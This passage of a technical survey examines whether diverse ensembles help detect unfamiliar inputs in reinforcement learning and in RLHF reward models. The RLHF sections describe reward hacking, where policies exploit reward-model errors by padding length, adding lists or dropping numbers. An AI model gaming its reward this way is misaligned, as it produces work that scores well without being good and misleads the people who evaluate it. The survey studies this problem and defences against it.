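Few studies directly compare deliberately diverse ensembles with homogeneous ones, for either density or dynamics models. Choi et al. and Haider et al. varied their ensemble members only through random initialization or data resampling. Haider et al. also compared single networks with ensembles, for one disturbance on HalfCheetah, and concluded that it was important to model both the noise and the uncertainty about the weights. This supports using an ensemble but does not show how its members should differ.

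Opinions differ on whether random initialization alone makes an ensemble diverse enough. *Which Model to Trust* (2021) cites evidence that random initialization makes resampling unnecessary, but warns that networks that don't predict noise may converge to similar parameters, which would cancel the benefit of having several.

The closest comparison is in *Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026), which builds an ensemble from one trained network. For each member, the method randomly changes the weights of a hidden layer, then refits the next layer by least squares so that the member reproduces the original network's intermediate outputs on a set of familiar inputs, called calibration data.

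For example, suppose a hidden unit outputs x − 1 when x is above 1 and zero otherwise, and the next layer multiplies this by 10. The calibration inputs lie between 2 and 3. A new member moves the unit's cut-off from 1 to 1.5, which lowers its output on all these inputs by 0.5. Adding 5 in the next layer restores the original predictions exactly. At x = 0 the unit outputs zero in both networks, so the original predicts 0 and the new member predicts 5. At x = 5, which is also outside the calibration range, both predict 40. Quint acknowledges that members can disagree little on an unfamiliar input if the correction still works there.

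Quint tested the method on image classifiers and on the dynamics of simulated robots under changed behaviour. On a simulated Ant, the members' disagreement increased with distance from the calibration data. The advantage Quint claims over separately trained networks is that the ensemble takes far fewer resources to build and store, which is not evidence that designed diversity detects more. The members also share any blind spots in the layers that the method leaves unchanged.

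Some recent detectors replace the ensemble with a world model, a learned model of the environment in which an agent can simulate the results of its actions. *A Simple Way to Incorporate Novelty Detection in World Models* (2023) scores the mismatch between predicted and observed states. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) takes a similar approach with DreamerV3, a widely used world model. Its detector predicts several states ahead and raises an alarm when the error in either the observations or the rewards crosses a threshold. The method assumes that the policy is unreliable wherever the world model is, because both learned from the same data. Neither detector can measure disagreement between models, so both miss unfamiliar states that the world model happens to predict well.

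### Several value estimates from one model

An agent with one world model and one value function can still obtain something like an ensemble. Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, let the model simulate k steps of the policy from a state s₀ and then apply the value function v to the state it reaches:

vₖ(s₀) = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏv(sₖ).

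The rewards r and the later states come from the model. With k = 0 the estimate uses only the value function, and as k grows it depends more on the model. The uncertainty score is the standard deviation of the estimates v₀ to vₙ.

In the gridworld described at the start, a square three steps from the goal has a value of 79.1. One simulated step gives −1 + 0.9 × 89 = 79.1, and two steps give −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 100 = 79.1, so the standard deviation of the three estimates is zero. If the value function instead gives 150 for this square, while the model's predictions and the values of the later squares are still correct, the estimates are 150, 79.1 and 79.1, and their standard deviation is about 33.

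The model and the value function can also be wrong together. Suppose the model predicts that the agent will stay where it is and earn 10 points at every step, and the value function gives that square a value of 100. Every estimate is then 100, since 10 + 0.9 × 100 = 100, and the standard deviation is zero whatever the true value is. Some training methods may encourage such agreement. Dreamer, for example, trains its value function only on trajectories simulated by its model, which makes the two more consistent without adding any real experience.

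Filos and colleagues attribute the diversity of the estimates to their mathematical forms, since each combines the same two sets of weights differently. The method resembles the mixed return models of Zanger and colleagues in this respect, but it needs no additional networks. Like the variance of a dynamics ensemble, the score is available before the agent acts, so it is just as slow to respond to changed dynamics.

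The paper tests whether the score detects unfamiliar states by removing every transition into one corner of a 5 by 5 gridworld from the training data. The estimates disagreed more in that corner than in visited squares. With up to 20 simulated steps, the pattern resembled that of separately trained value functions that differed only in random initialization and training randomness. In five video games with generated levels, disagreement was low on training levels and higher on new ones, and it fell on new levels as the number of training levels grew. These results are averages over levels, and the paper reports no AUROC for them.

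The numerical comparison with explicit ensembles measured return, which has a maximum of 1,000. A simulated walker had to learn from images while all rewards below a certain level were set to zero, which made useful behaviour harder to discover. All the agents in the table except plain Dreamer planned their actions with the model, and the last three also received a bonus for disagreement.

| Rewards set to zero | Dreamer | Mean of the estimates, no bonus | Ensemble of value functions | Ensemble of world models | One model and value function |
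|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 720 | 860 | 1,000 | 910 | 1,000 |
| Below 0.3 | 570 | 690 | 980 | 730 | 1,000 |
| Below 0.5 | 80 | 210 | 280 | 210 | 330 |

At the middle level, adding the bonus raised the return from 690 to 1,000, so the disagreement helped beyond averaging the estimates. The single model and value function also clearly outperformed the ensemble of world models at that level. Its lead over the ensemble of value functions was small at every level, and each figure is an average of only three runs. Filos and colleagues claim only that an agent with a model and a value function already has the disagreement signal, not that their method is better than explicit ensembles.

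## Reward models built on the same pretrained network

The members of a reward-model ensemble for language usually start from the same pretrained network. Researchers can instead pretrain several networks separately and build one member on each.

### Training a language model against a learned reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns from their choices to score single responses. The usual loss assumes that a person prefers response y₁ to y₂ with probability

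1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂)))),

where r is the score. Scores of 2 and 1 give 73%. The language model then acts as the policy, with the prompt as its state and the response as its action, and RL raises the average score of its responses. Most methods also subtract a penalty, with weight λ, on the KL divergence, which measures how far the response probabilities have moved from those of the original model.

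Training moves the policy's responses away from those that people compared. If the reward model overrates long answers, the policy writes longer and longer ones, until they are longer than any in the data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats this problem, known as reward hacking, as a decision made with a misspecified model, where a good fit to the comparisons gives no guarantee once the score is being optimized. Best-of-n sampling has a similar effect without training. It draws n responses and returns the highest-scoring one, so as n grows, the reward model is more likely to have overrated the response it selects.

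The loss depends only on differences between scores, so a constant offset between ensemble members can distort the ensemble's variance. If one member scores two responses 2 and 1 and another scores them 12 and 11, both predict a 73% chance that the first response is preferred, yet the variance on each response is 25. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores towards zero.

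### Five reward models from one base

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, the first study of ensembles against reward hacking in language models, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned five copies of one pretrained network on the same data. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the new output layer and the order of the data. A much larger "gold" reward model, instead of people, labeled the preferences and judged the final responses. In some runs the researchers flipped 25% of the labels, because human annotators often disagree.

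The experiments compared three ways to combine the five scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. With best-of-n sampling, the ensembles improved the final gold score over single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance penalty kept the gold score from falling as n grew to 12,500, but the mean did not when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent a decline. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which lowered performance.

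Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance between members during PPO. With noisy labels, it rose about 2.5 times when the policy maximised the mean, but only about 20% under the variance penalty. The larger rise is direct evidence that disagreement grows as responses move away from the data. The smaller rise is ambiguous, because the penalty rewards the policy for finding responses on which the members agree, even if they are wrong. In that case, the same variance would be of little use for detecting out-of-distribution responses.

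### Different pretraining seeds

According to Eisenstein and colleagues, Gleave and Irving had reported negative results with reward ensembles and suspected that the shared pretrained network was the cause. To test the effect of pretraining, Eisenstein's team pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. A *pretrain ensemble* combined five reward models with different pretraining seeds, and a *finetune ensemble* combined five fine-tuned from the same pretrained model.

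Both ensembles are homogeneous, but randomness enters earlier in the pretrain ensemble. The pretraining seed determined both the starting weights and the part of the text corpus each network was trained on, so the comparison does not separate their effects.

The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, continuing a dialogue helpfully, and summarising news articles faithfully. On held-out comparisons, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The largest ones were 71.4% accurate on the Reddit comparisons, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

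The reward models' differences appeared on responses selected for high scores. When one of the largest models chose the best of 64 Reddit summaries, its own average score rose from 0.67 to 2.88. Models from the same pretrained network gave the chosen summaries 2.63, which made the apparent gain 11% smaller, and models from other pretrained networks gave them 2.35, which made it 24% smaller. Two models with the same pretraining seed chose the same summary 43% of the time, compared with 26% for different seeds and less than 2% by chance.

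Agreement between the reward models also fell during RL, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the pretraining seeds differed. A detector needs this kind of disagreement on unfamiliar inputs, but the measurement averages over many responses and gives no false-alarm rate.

Each ensemble used its mean score to choose a response from 64 candidates for Reddit summaries and 32 for dialogue. To measure quality, a larger reward model compared each chosen response with one from the original policy. The table gives the main results, which are the percentages of prompts on which the chosen response won.

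| Task | Parameters per reward model | Single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 220 million | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| Reddit summaries | 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| Reddit summaries | 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Dialogue | 220 million | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Dialogue | 770 million | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| Dialogue | 3 billion | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

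Using different pretraining seeds improved every row, but pretraining five networks takes considerable compute. The gains came from averaging the models' scores rather than from treating disagreement as a warning. For the largest models on Reddit summaries, subtracting the standard deviation from the mean gave 89.5% and taking the minimum gave 88.3%, both below the plain mean. These conservative scores slightly beat the mean only with smaller models. This may partly explain why the results differ from those of Coste and colleagues, whose main experiments used noisy labels and reward models of only 44 million parameters.

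RL put the ensembles under more pressure. In the dialogue task with the smallest reward models, the larger evaluator gave the trained policies these average scores:

| KL penalty λ | Single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

The pretrain ensemble's score held up much better under the weaker penalties, but it also fell in the last row. With larger reward models, pretrain ensembles showed no such decline under this evaluator. However, the evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may have shared some of their errors. Comparisons by a separate language model, which was prompted to judge the responses without being trained on that data, showed more reward hacking.

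### Errors that all members shared

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for changes in the responses that the ensembles failed to prevent. In the dialogue task, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. After RL, roughly 50% of answers contained lists when the reward came from the ensemble, and the same was true for three of its five members. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. News summaries became shorter and dropped numbers, because a summary that claims less is easier to keep faithful. Pretrain and finetune ensembles performed about equally well on news summarization.

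The Reddit case shows how members can disagree only slightly and all be wrong. People had preferred somewhat longer summaries. Suppose five members add 0.90, 0.95, 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10 points for every extra 100 characters. For 300 extra characters, the mean rises by 3 points, but the standard deviation rises by only 0.2. A score that subtracts one standard deviation still gives the policy 2.8 more points for padding.

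Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that scores alone cannot identify an error shared by all the reward models, so no formula for combining the scores can remove it completely. If five reward models all give a response 8 points, its true quality may be 8, or it may be 3 with a shared error of 5. The scores, and therefore every measure of disagreement, are identical in both cases. Telling the cases apart requires outside evidence, such as a verified answer, or a further assumption about the errors.

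### Ensembles after 2023

Much of the later work reduced the computation ensembles need by having members share more parameters. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three linear output heads on one network and reached gold scores similar to those of three full reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which LoRA adapters (small trainable additions inside the network) prevented reward hacking better than separate linear heads did. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes another way to save computation, which is to average the members' weights into a single model. That model may score responses more reliably, but it no longer has separate members whose disagreement could signal a problem.

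*RewardUQ* (2026) compared four uncertainty estimates: an ensemble of small networks on fixed features, an ensemble of LoRA adapters, dropout, and a Bayesian linear output layer. It scored each method by how often its predictions were confident when right and when wrong. No method was consistently best, and the size and previous training of the underlying network mattered most. The two methods that kept this network fixed improved greatly when it had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. Each estimate relied on a single pretrained network. The tests also used a fixed benchmark, so they do not show how the estimates perform when training pushes a policy toward the reward model's errors.

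*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy against a more varied panel. Four language models from different developers judged solutions to school mathematics problems, and the reward was the average log-probability they assigned to "Yes". One judge was the model being trained, and the other three stayed fixed. Accuracy improved at first, then declined with longer training while the reward kept rising. Using judges pretrained by different organisations therefore did not prevent reward hacking. Because the reward was a plain average, the experiment does not show whether disagreement among the judges would have revealed the problem.

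Afrin and Shihab estimated that four judges, drawn from a pool covering three model families, reduced the variance of the average error only as much as about 1.5 independent judges would. This lowered the typical error by about 18%, whereas four independent judges would have halved it.

In a separate test, each method chose among 32 answers to school mathematics problems. Five judges together chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Using the plain mean gave a correct choice on 10.0% of problems and using an uncertainty penalty gave one on 10.8%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The model that wrote the answers was weak, and only 3% of its answers were correct, so stronger models might give different results.

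### When two goals earn the same reward

CoinRun, a two-dimensional platform game, isolates a problem that adding ensemble members may not solve. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent started at the left of each level and earned 10 points for reaching a coin, which was always at the right end during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often missed it and ran competently to the end of the level.

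That experiment trained a policy on the true reward, but the ambiguity would also affect learned reward models. The rules "touching the coin" and "standing at the right end" predict the same reward on every training screen. If all five members of an ensemble learn the second rule, they will all assign 10 points to an agent at the right end, even when the coin is behind the agent.

A diversity measure based on training predictions cannot detect this. An ensemble of five "right end" models and an ensemble that mixes both rules would make identical predictions on the training screens, so the measure would be zero for both. Rewarding different predictions on those screens would only worsen the fit. Comparing the networks' internal features might help, but networks with different features can still extrapolate in the same way.

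More varied training data can remove the ambiguity. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere. But someone has to foresee the ambiguity and collect rewarded examples that resolve it.

### Training members to disagree on unlabelled data

Unlabelled examples can reveal the ambiguity without resolving it. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, start from the observation that gradient training favours the simplest feature that fits the data, so ordinary members may all rely on the same one. Their method, D-BAT, first trains one classifier in the usual way. A second classifier then learns the same labels but pays a penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabelled data from the new conditions. UARL's repulsive data has a similar role, but D-BAT compares two members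 directly. For two classes, the penalty on an unlabelled input is

−log(p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to the first class.

In CoinRun, the classes could be "reward" and "no reward", and the unlabelled data could be screens with the coin in new places. Suppose the first model has learned to reward reaching the right end, and gives a reward probability of 0.99 when the agent stands at the wall without the coin. The penalty is 3.92 if the second model also gives 0.99, but only 0.02 if it gives 0.01. Rewarding the agent for touching the coin fits every training label and still allows this disagreement, so the penalty makes the second model more likely to learn that rule. Disagreement between the two models could then be a sign that the reward is ambiguous.

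The choice of unlabelled data matters. If every new screen also had a different background colour, the second model could keep the "right end" rule and reverse its answer whenever the new colour appeared. It would then disagree with the first model on the unlabelled screens without learning anything about coins, and both models could be wrong when the coin had moved but the background was the old colour.

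*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) also trains models to disagree on unlabelled target data, then uses a few labels from that data to choose among the models. A detector could skip the second step, but an agent that has to act needs a way to decide which reward is right.

Both methods were developed for supervised learning, and the closest tests in RL did not measure detection. *Diversify & Conquer* (2023) trained classifier heads to make statistically independent predictions on target data and used the heads' disagreement to choose goals for an exploring agent. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent called ACE that compared unrewarded CoinRun test levels with its training data and formed two hypotheses about the reward. Given one extra bit of information to choose between them, ACE turned back for the coin where the standard agent stayed stuck at the end of the level.

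For a language reward model, the policy's own responses could supply the unlabelled data with little extra work. Lists would be a promising first test because they were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so a second ensemble member could score them low and still fit the comparisons almost as well. Long summaries would be harder, because people slightly preferred them and a member that penalised length would contradict some of its labels.

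## Experiments in which diversity did not help or did harm

An ensemble of four networks has four times as many weights as each member, so its advantage over a single network may come from its size rather than from differences between its members. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues compared ensembles of image classifiers with larger single networks of about the same accuracy in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022).

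### Ensembles against one larger network

For each of ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes), the researchers used a homogeneous ensemble of five networks that differed only in their starting weights and the order of the training data. The OOD images showed the same classes as the training images. Some were new photographs collected in the same way as the originals, some were ImageNet photographs shrunk to CIFAR-10 size, and some were test images with added blur, fog or noise.

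Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet 18 networks with a single, wider network. The ensemble classified 94.26% of familiar images correctly, and the wider network 94.28%. On newly collected images, the figures were 86.10% and 86.26%. For every image, they also measured how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on the prediction of one ResNet 18. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar images and about 0.77 on the new ones, so ensembling and widening helped on largely the same images. Some correlation is inevitable because both improvements are measured against the same baseline. But when the researchers replaced the ensemble with another single network, or the wide network with another ensemble, a statistical test detected no difference in the pattern.

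They also plotted accuracy on OOD images against accuracy on familiar images for 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks. The single networks lay close to a straight line, and the ensembles lay on the same line, including those that combined different architectures. An ensemble was therefore about as accurate on OOD images as a single network with the same accuracy on familiar images.

The part of the study closest to detection concerns disagreement itself. For class probabilities p, the researchers defined a network's uncertainty U as 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. The uncertainty of the averaged prediction then splits exactly into two parts:

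U of the average = variance between members + average U of the members.

Suppose one member gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Each member has U = 0.18, their average prediction has U = 0.5, and the variance accounts for the remaining 0.32. If both members instead give 0.5 and 0.5, their average prediction still has U = 0.5, but the variance is zero.

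The variance was higher on OOD images than on familiar ones, as a detector requires. But among images with the same average member uncertainty, the variance was nearly the same for OOD and familiar images. Most differences were a few percent or statistically insignificant, though larger ones appeared in scattered cases of artificial corruption. If the match were exact, a detector that already used the members' average uncertainty would gain nothing by adding their variance. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* shows that such a match is not inevitable, using a Gaussian process fitted to 25 points between 0 and 5. Its variance was much higher between −5 and 0 than in the fitted range, even at equal noise levels.

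The ensembles still outperformed their own members, and training one network to match an ensemble is not always easy. By one measure, the ensembles' confidence estimates were also more accurate than expected on the newly collected CIFAR-10 images.

The result does not transfer directly to value functions. A single classifier outputs probabilities, which carry some information about uncertainty, whereas a value network might output 89 with no indication of how reliable that number is. If the network outputs a return distribution, its spread reflects chance in the returns, not the reliability of the prediction. Disagreement between ensemble members may therefore add more to a value network than to a classifier. In addition, all the OOD images belonged to classes in the training data, and the study does not report AUROC.

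### Members that are already confident and correct

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, changed the amount of disagreement deliberately. They trained 574 ensembles on four image datasets, mostly with four members each, and added one of four loss terms that could either reward or penalise differences between the members' predictions. The effect on the ensemble's accuracy depended on the size of the networks:

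| Networks | Diversity encouraged | Diversity discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Better in 73% of 86 ensembles | Worse in 56% of 82, unchanged in 40% |
| Large | Worse in 61% of 134 ensembles, no significant change in 29% | Similar or better in 74% of 149 |

On ImageNet, encouraging diversity most strongly lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 70.2%, while mildly discouraging it left accuracy at 71.4%. Accuracy on the newly collected CIFAR-10 images showed the same pattern as on familiar ones.

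Abe and colleagues attribute the harm to the fact that a probability can't exceed 1. If two members both give the correct class a probability of 0.99, neither can go much higher, so they can disagree much only if one goes lower. If one drops to 0.59, the average falls to 0.79 and the ensemble's log loss rises from 0.01 to 0.24. If both start at 0.5, one can rise to 0.7 while the other falls to 0.3 without changing the average. Large networks are confident and correct on most images, so most of the disagreement they can add is harmful. Small networks make more uncertain and mistaken predictions, and disagreement on those can cancel errors.

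An ordinary ensemble correctly classified most of the images on which encouraging diversity had produced the most disagreement, so the loss terms also affected correct predictions. They would have done no harm if they had affected only mistakes. Label smoothing, which discourages near-certain predictions, made large networks less vulnerable to this harm, as expected from the explanation. Large image classifiers trained with squared error instead of log loss could even benefit from encouraging diversity, because their outputs have no upper limit and one member's overestimate can offset another's underestimate.

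Differences in architecture do no such direct harm. Abe and colleagues assembled 1,050 mixed ensembles for CIFAR-10 and 427 for ImageNet. When the members were equally good on average, mixed ensembles usually did slightly better than uniform ones, which fits the advantage that Zanger and colleagues found for mixing two forms of return model. But the best ensembles had the best members and very little diversity, on OOD images as well as familiar ones. In a separate test with simple models of handwritten digits, diversity grew with model size until the models could just fit the training data perfectly, then shrank as size increased further. Designers who enlarge the networks in a detector should therefore check whether its members still disagree enough.

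### The same trade-off for value estimates

With squared error, the trade-off between diversity and the quality of the members has an exact form. Let y be the true value of an input, fₖ the prediction of member k and f̄ the average of the K predictions. Each member's error can be written as

fₖ − y = (fₖ − f̄) + (f̄ − y).

Squaring both sides and averaging over the members gives three terms. The cross term contains the average of fₖ − f̄, which is zero, so it disappears. Rearranging what is left gives

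(f̄ − y)² = (1/K) · Σₖ (fₖ − y)² − (1/K) · Σₖ (fₖ − f̄)².

The ensemble's error equals its members' average error minus their diversity, which is the disagreement score u(x) introduced at the start. Abe and colleagues use the same identity for class probabilities, and Danesh and colleagues use a rearranged form of it for their critics.

Take two members and a true value of 89:

| Predictions | Average member error | Diversity | Ensemble error |
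|---|---|---|---|
| 79 and 103 | 148 | 144 | 4 |
| 75 and 103 | 196 | 196 | 0 |
| 73 and 109 | 328 | 324 | 4 |
| 79 and 115 | 388 | 324 | 64 |

The last three rows all have more diversity than the first, but the ensemble improves only when diversity rises by more than the members' average error. Moving 79 down to 75 adds 52 to the diversity and 48 to the average error, so the ensemble improves. Moving both members outwards by 6 adds 180 to both quantities, so the ensemble's error stays the same. Moving 103 up to 115 adds 180 to the diversity but 240 to the average error, so the ensemble gets worse.

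If the true value is 89 and both members predict it, the ensemble's error is zero and diversity cannot improve it. Unlike probabilities, however, values can move apart without changing the average, as when the two predictions become 79 and 99. This does not harm an agent that uses the average, but an agent that takes the minimum of its critics would use 79 instead of 89.

A diversity loss can make detection worse even when the ensemble's average prediction stays accurate. Suppose five members have an expected variance of 0.5 on familiar inputs and 3 on unfamiliar ones, and the loss term adds 10 to both. The gap is still 2.5, but the noise in each estimate has grown, because by the earlier formula it is 71% of the mean for five members. The scores are now 10.5 ± 7.4 and 13 ± 9.2, which overlap almost completely.

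Diversity can help detect unfamiliar inputs even if it doesn't improve accuracy, a benefit that an experiment measuring only the ensemble's accuracy would miss. Suppose an unfamiliar square is worth 40 and both members predict 150. The ensemble's squared error is 12,100 and the disagreement is zero, so a detector that relies on disagreement can't flag the square. If the members instead predict 130 and 170, their average squared error rises to 12,500 and the diversity to 400. The ensemble's error is still 12,100, but the detector can now flag the square.

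### Disagreement confined to unfamiliar inputs

Defenders of designed diversity can therefore reply that the 2023 loss terms rewarded disagreement on training images, where a detector needs its members to agree, rather than on other inputs, where it needs them to disagree. Abe and colleagues do not rule this out. They found no consistent benefit from encouraging diversity in large networks except where a method had additional training data, and one of their exceptions is a method for novelty detection. They also left out methods that diversify the members' gradients, as EDAC does.

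In RL, EDAC's gradient term distinguished random actions from recorded ones far better than a variance term did. The critics trained to disagree on perturbed simulations also distinguished familiar from altered physics better than ordinary critics did.

Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, report AUROC for image classifiers trained with and without a diversity term. Their method, SED, adapts the D-BAT penalty for agreement. It applies the penalty to training images, so it needs no unlabelled OOD data. Hard images get more weight, calculated as the ensemble's loss on the image divided by the square of the batch's average loss. An image with twice the average loss therefore gets a weight of 0.5 early in training, when the average is 4, and a weight of 4 once the average has fallen to 0.5. To save computation,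 SED compares only one random pair of members per batch and trains only the last two layers of a pretrained network.

The accompanying disagreement score is the sum, over all classes, of the highest probability that any member gives each class (the published formula also divides by the number of classes, which does not affect the ranking). With five members, the sum is 1 if their predictions are identical and 5 if each is certain of a different class. The usual alternative is a confidence score, which is the highest class probability in the averaged prediction. A low confidence score suggests an OOD image.

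Rubinstein and colleagues trained on ImageNet and tested on corrupted ImageNet images and on two collections, iNaturalist and OpenImages, whose classes were not in the training data. Their version of D-BAT used unlabelled pictures from another dataset, ImageNet-R. The AUROC values were:

| Classifier and score | Mild corruption | Severe corruption | iNaturalist | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
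| One network, confidence | 0.615 | 0.833 | 0.958 | 0.909 |
| Plain ensemble, confidence | 0.619 | 0.835 | 0.958 | 0.911 |
| Ensemble with varied hyperparameters, confidence | 0.642 | 0.861 | 0.969 | 0.923 |
| Plain ensemble, disagreement | 0.565 | 0.625 | 0.592 | 0.589 |
| D-BAT, disagreement | 0.599 | 0.850 | 0.971 | 0.939 |
| SED, disagreement | 0.681 | 0.894 | 0.977 | 0.941 |

The plain ensemble barely improved on a single network when both used confidence, in line with the 2022 comparison. Disagreement among its members was a poor way to detect out-of-distribution inputs, but it became a good one when the members were trained to disagree. This training probably made more difference here than it would with fully separate networks, because the members shared all but two layers.

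SED's better detection came with lower accuracy on familiar images. The single network classified 85.4% of them correctly, while the SED ensemble that detected new classes best reached 82.9% and the one that detected corruption best reached only 1.0%. The five members of this last ensemble nearly always named five different classes on familiar images, so it could only serve as a detector alongside another classifier. It could still detect corruption because its disagreement score was somewhat lower on familiar images (3.98) than on mildly (4.16) and severely (4.46) corrupted ones. The researchers also selected each SED ensemble by its detection score on the OOD datasets, which a designer without OOD examples could not do.

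The D-BAT results support the defenders' reply better than the SED results do. D-BAT's penalty acted on images from outside the training set, and its accuracy was 85.2%, almost the same as the single network's. On the two datasets with new classes, its AUROC was within 0.006 of SED's, but it exceeded that of the ensemble with varied hyperparameters and a confidence score by only 0.002 and 0.016. On corrupted images, D-BAT did slightly worse than that ensemble.

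### Agents that learn from one another's data

Diversity can also harm the members through the data they collect. In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) trained bootstrapped DQN agents on 55 Atari games. Each agent had ten fully separate networks that took turns playing whole episodes and learned from a shared store of experience. They compared each member with a single agent that used a network of the same size and trained on the same total amount of data. They made the same comparison with SAC on four simulated robots.

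The individual members did worse than the lone agent in most of the games and on three of the four robots. When the ten members acted together at test time, by majority vote in the games and by averaging their actions on the robots, they often recovered the lost performance. In most games where the voting ensemble beat the lone agent, its individual members were clearly worse than it. Lin and colleagues conclude that the gains in those games came mostly from voting rather than better exploration. Better exploration may still have helped, while each member's poorer learning hid the benefit.

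Each of the ten members had produced only about a tenth of the data it trained on. To test whether this alone could explain the loss, the researchers trained pairs of agents on identical batches from a shared replay buffer. In each pair, an active agent played 90% of the episodes and a passive agent played the other 10%. The passive agent did much worse. The gap was about as large as the one between a lone agent and an ensemble member, and the two gaps tended to be large in the same games. Raising the passive agent's share of the episodes narrowed its gap with the active agent.

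Bootstrapping is a likely reason. A single agent can correct an overestimated action value by trying the action, but an ensemble member acts in only one episode in ten, and the other members may have no reason to try that action. Meanwhile, the member's bootstrapped targets spread the error to its other value estimates.

Several obvious remedies failed or had a cost:

- A larger store of experience helped on two robots but left most of the gap in the Atari games that the researchers tested.
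- Drawing at least half of each member's batches from its own experience did not help, and neither did switching the acting member at every step.
- Smaller ensembles and shared layers improved the individual members, but their votes became more alike and voting gained less.

The remedy that Lin and colleagues propose, cross-ensemble representation learning (CERL), keeps the networks separate but gives each of them ten output heads. One head estimates the value of the member's own policy and is the only one used for acting. The other nine learn the values of the other members' policies, which forces the hidden layers to represent features that matter to all ten. Head j of member i learns from the target

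r + γ · Q̄ⱼ(s′, aⱼ′),

where Q̄ⱼ is a slowly updated copy of member j's own value estimate and aⱼ′ is the action that member j would choose next. In the Atari networks, the extra heads add at most 5% to the number of weights. On a simulated humanoid, CERL reduced the gap between a lone agent and an ensemble member from roughly 3,000 points of return to about 500. Combined with voting or averaging, it gave the best overall results on both the games and the robots. Adding the same number of weights without the extra learning task had almost no effect.

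These results concern return, but they point to a problem for detectors built from exploring ensembles. Two members can disagree about a state that is common in the shared data because one of them has seldom acted there and has never corrected its estimate. They can also disagree because each is estimating the value of its own policy, which probably caused the below-chance AUROC values that Bykovets and colleagues found with PPO. More exploration by the other members would not prevent either kind of false alarm. Lin and colleagues note that their argument does not apply to ensembles in which a single policy acts, so a designer can avoid the problem by training several critics for one policy.

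CERL might also provide such critics without a separate training run. For any policy j, each of the ten networks has a head that estimates its value, and these ten heads learn from the same target. Their variance would measure disagreement about a single quantity, whereas the variance of the ten main heads reflects both uncertainty about values and differences between policies. Lin and colleagues used the additional heads only to improve the hidden layers. An AUROC test on altered game levels could compare the two variances.

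## How benchmarks test these detectors

Most detection results so far come from researchers who tested their own method on changes they chose themselves. A benchmark fixes the changes, labels and measures so that every detector is tested the same way. Several benchmarks exist for RL agents, and their rankings differ. For example, the dynamics ensemble of Haider and colleagues, which scores an input by its smallest prediction error, does no better than chance in one set of tests but ranks first in another.

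### Altered physics and corrupted images

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call an input out-of-distribution if it departs from the distribution of the training data. They produced such inputs by changing the environment after training. They multiplied or divided quantities such as gravity, mass and length by up to 10 for a cart that balances a pole, and by up to 20 for a pendulum. For the video game Pong, where the agent sees images, they added noise to the images, blurred them or pixelated them.

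They then tested the detectors on the versions in which the trained agent failed. This restricts the test to changes that matter for the task, but it leaves out changes that the policy can compensate for, which may be harder to detect because the states stay normal.

The benchmark compared dropout, DropConnect (which switches off single weights instead of whole units) and a homogeneous ensemble whose members had different starting weights. The best AUROC values were:

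| Environment | Dropout | DropConnect | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 0.780 | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| Pendulum | 0.727 | 0.726 | 0.619 |
| Pong | not tested | 0.828 | 0.910 |

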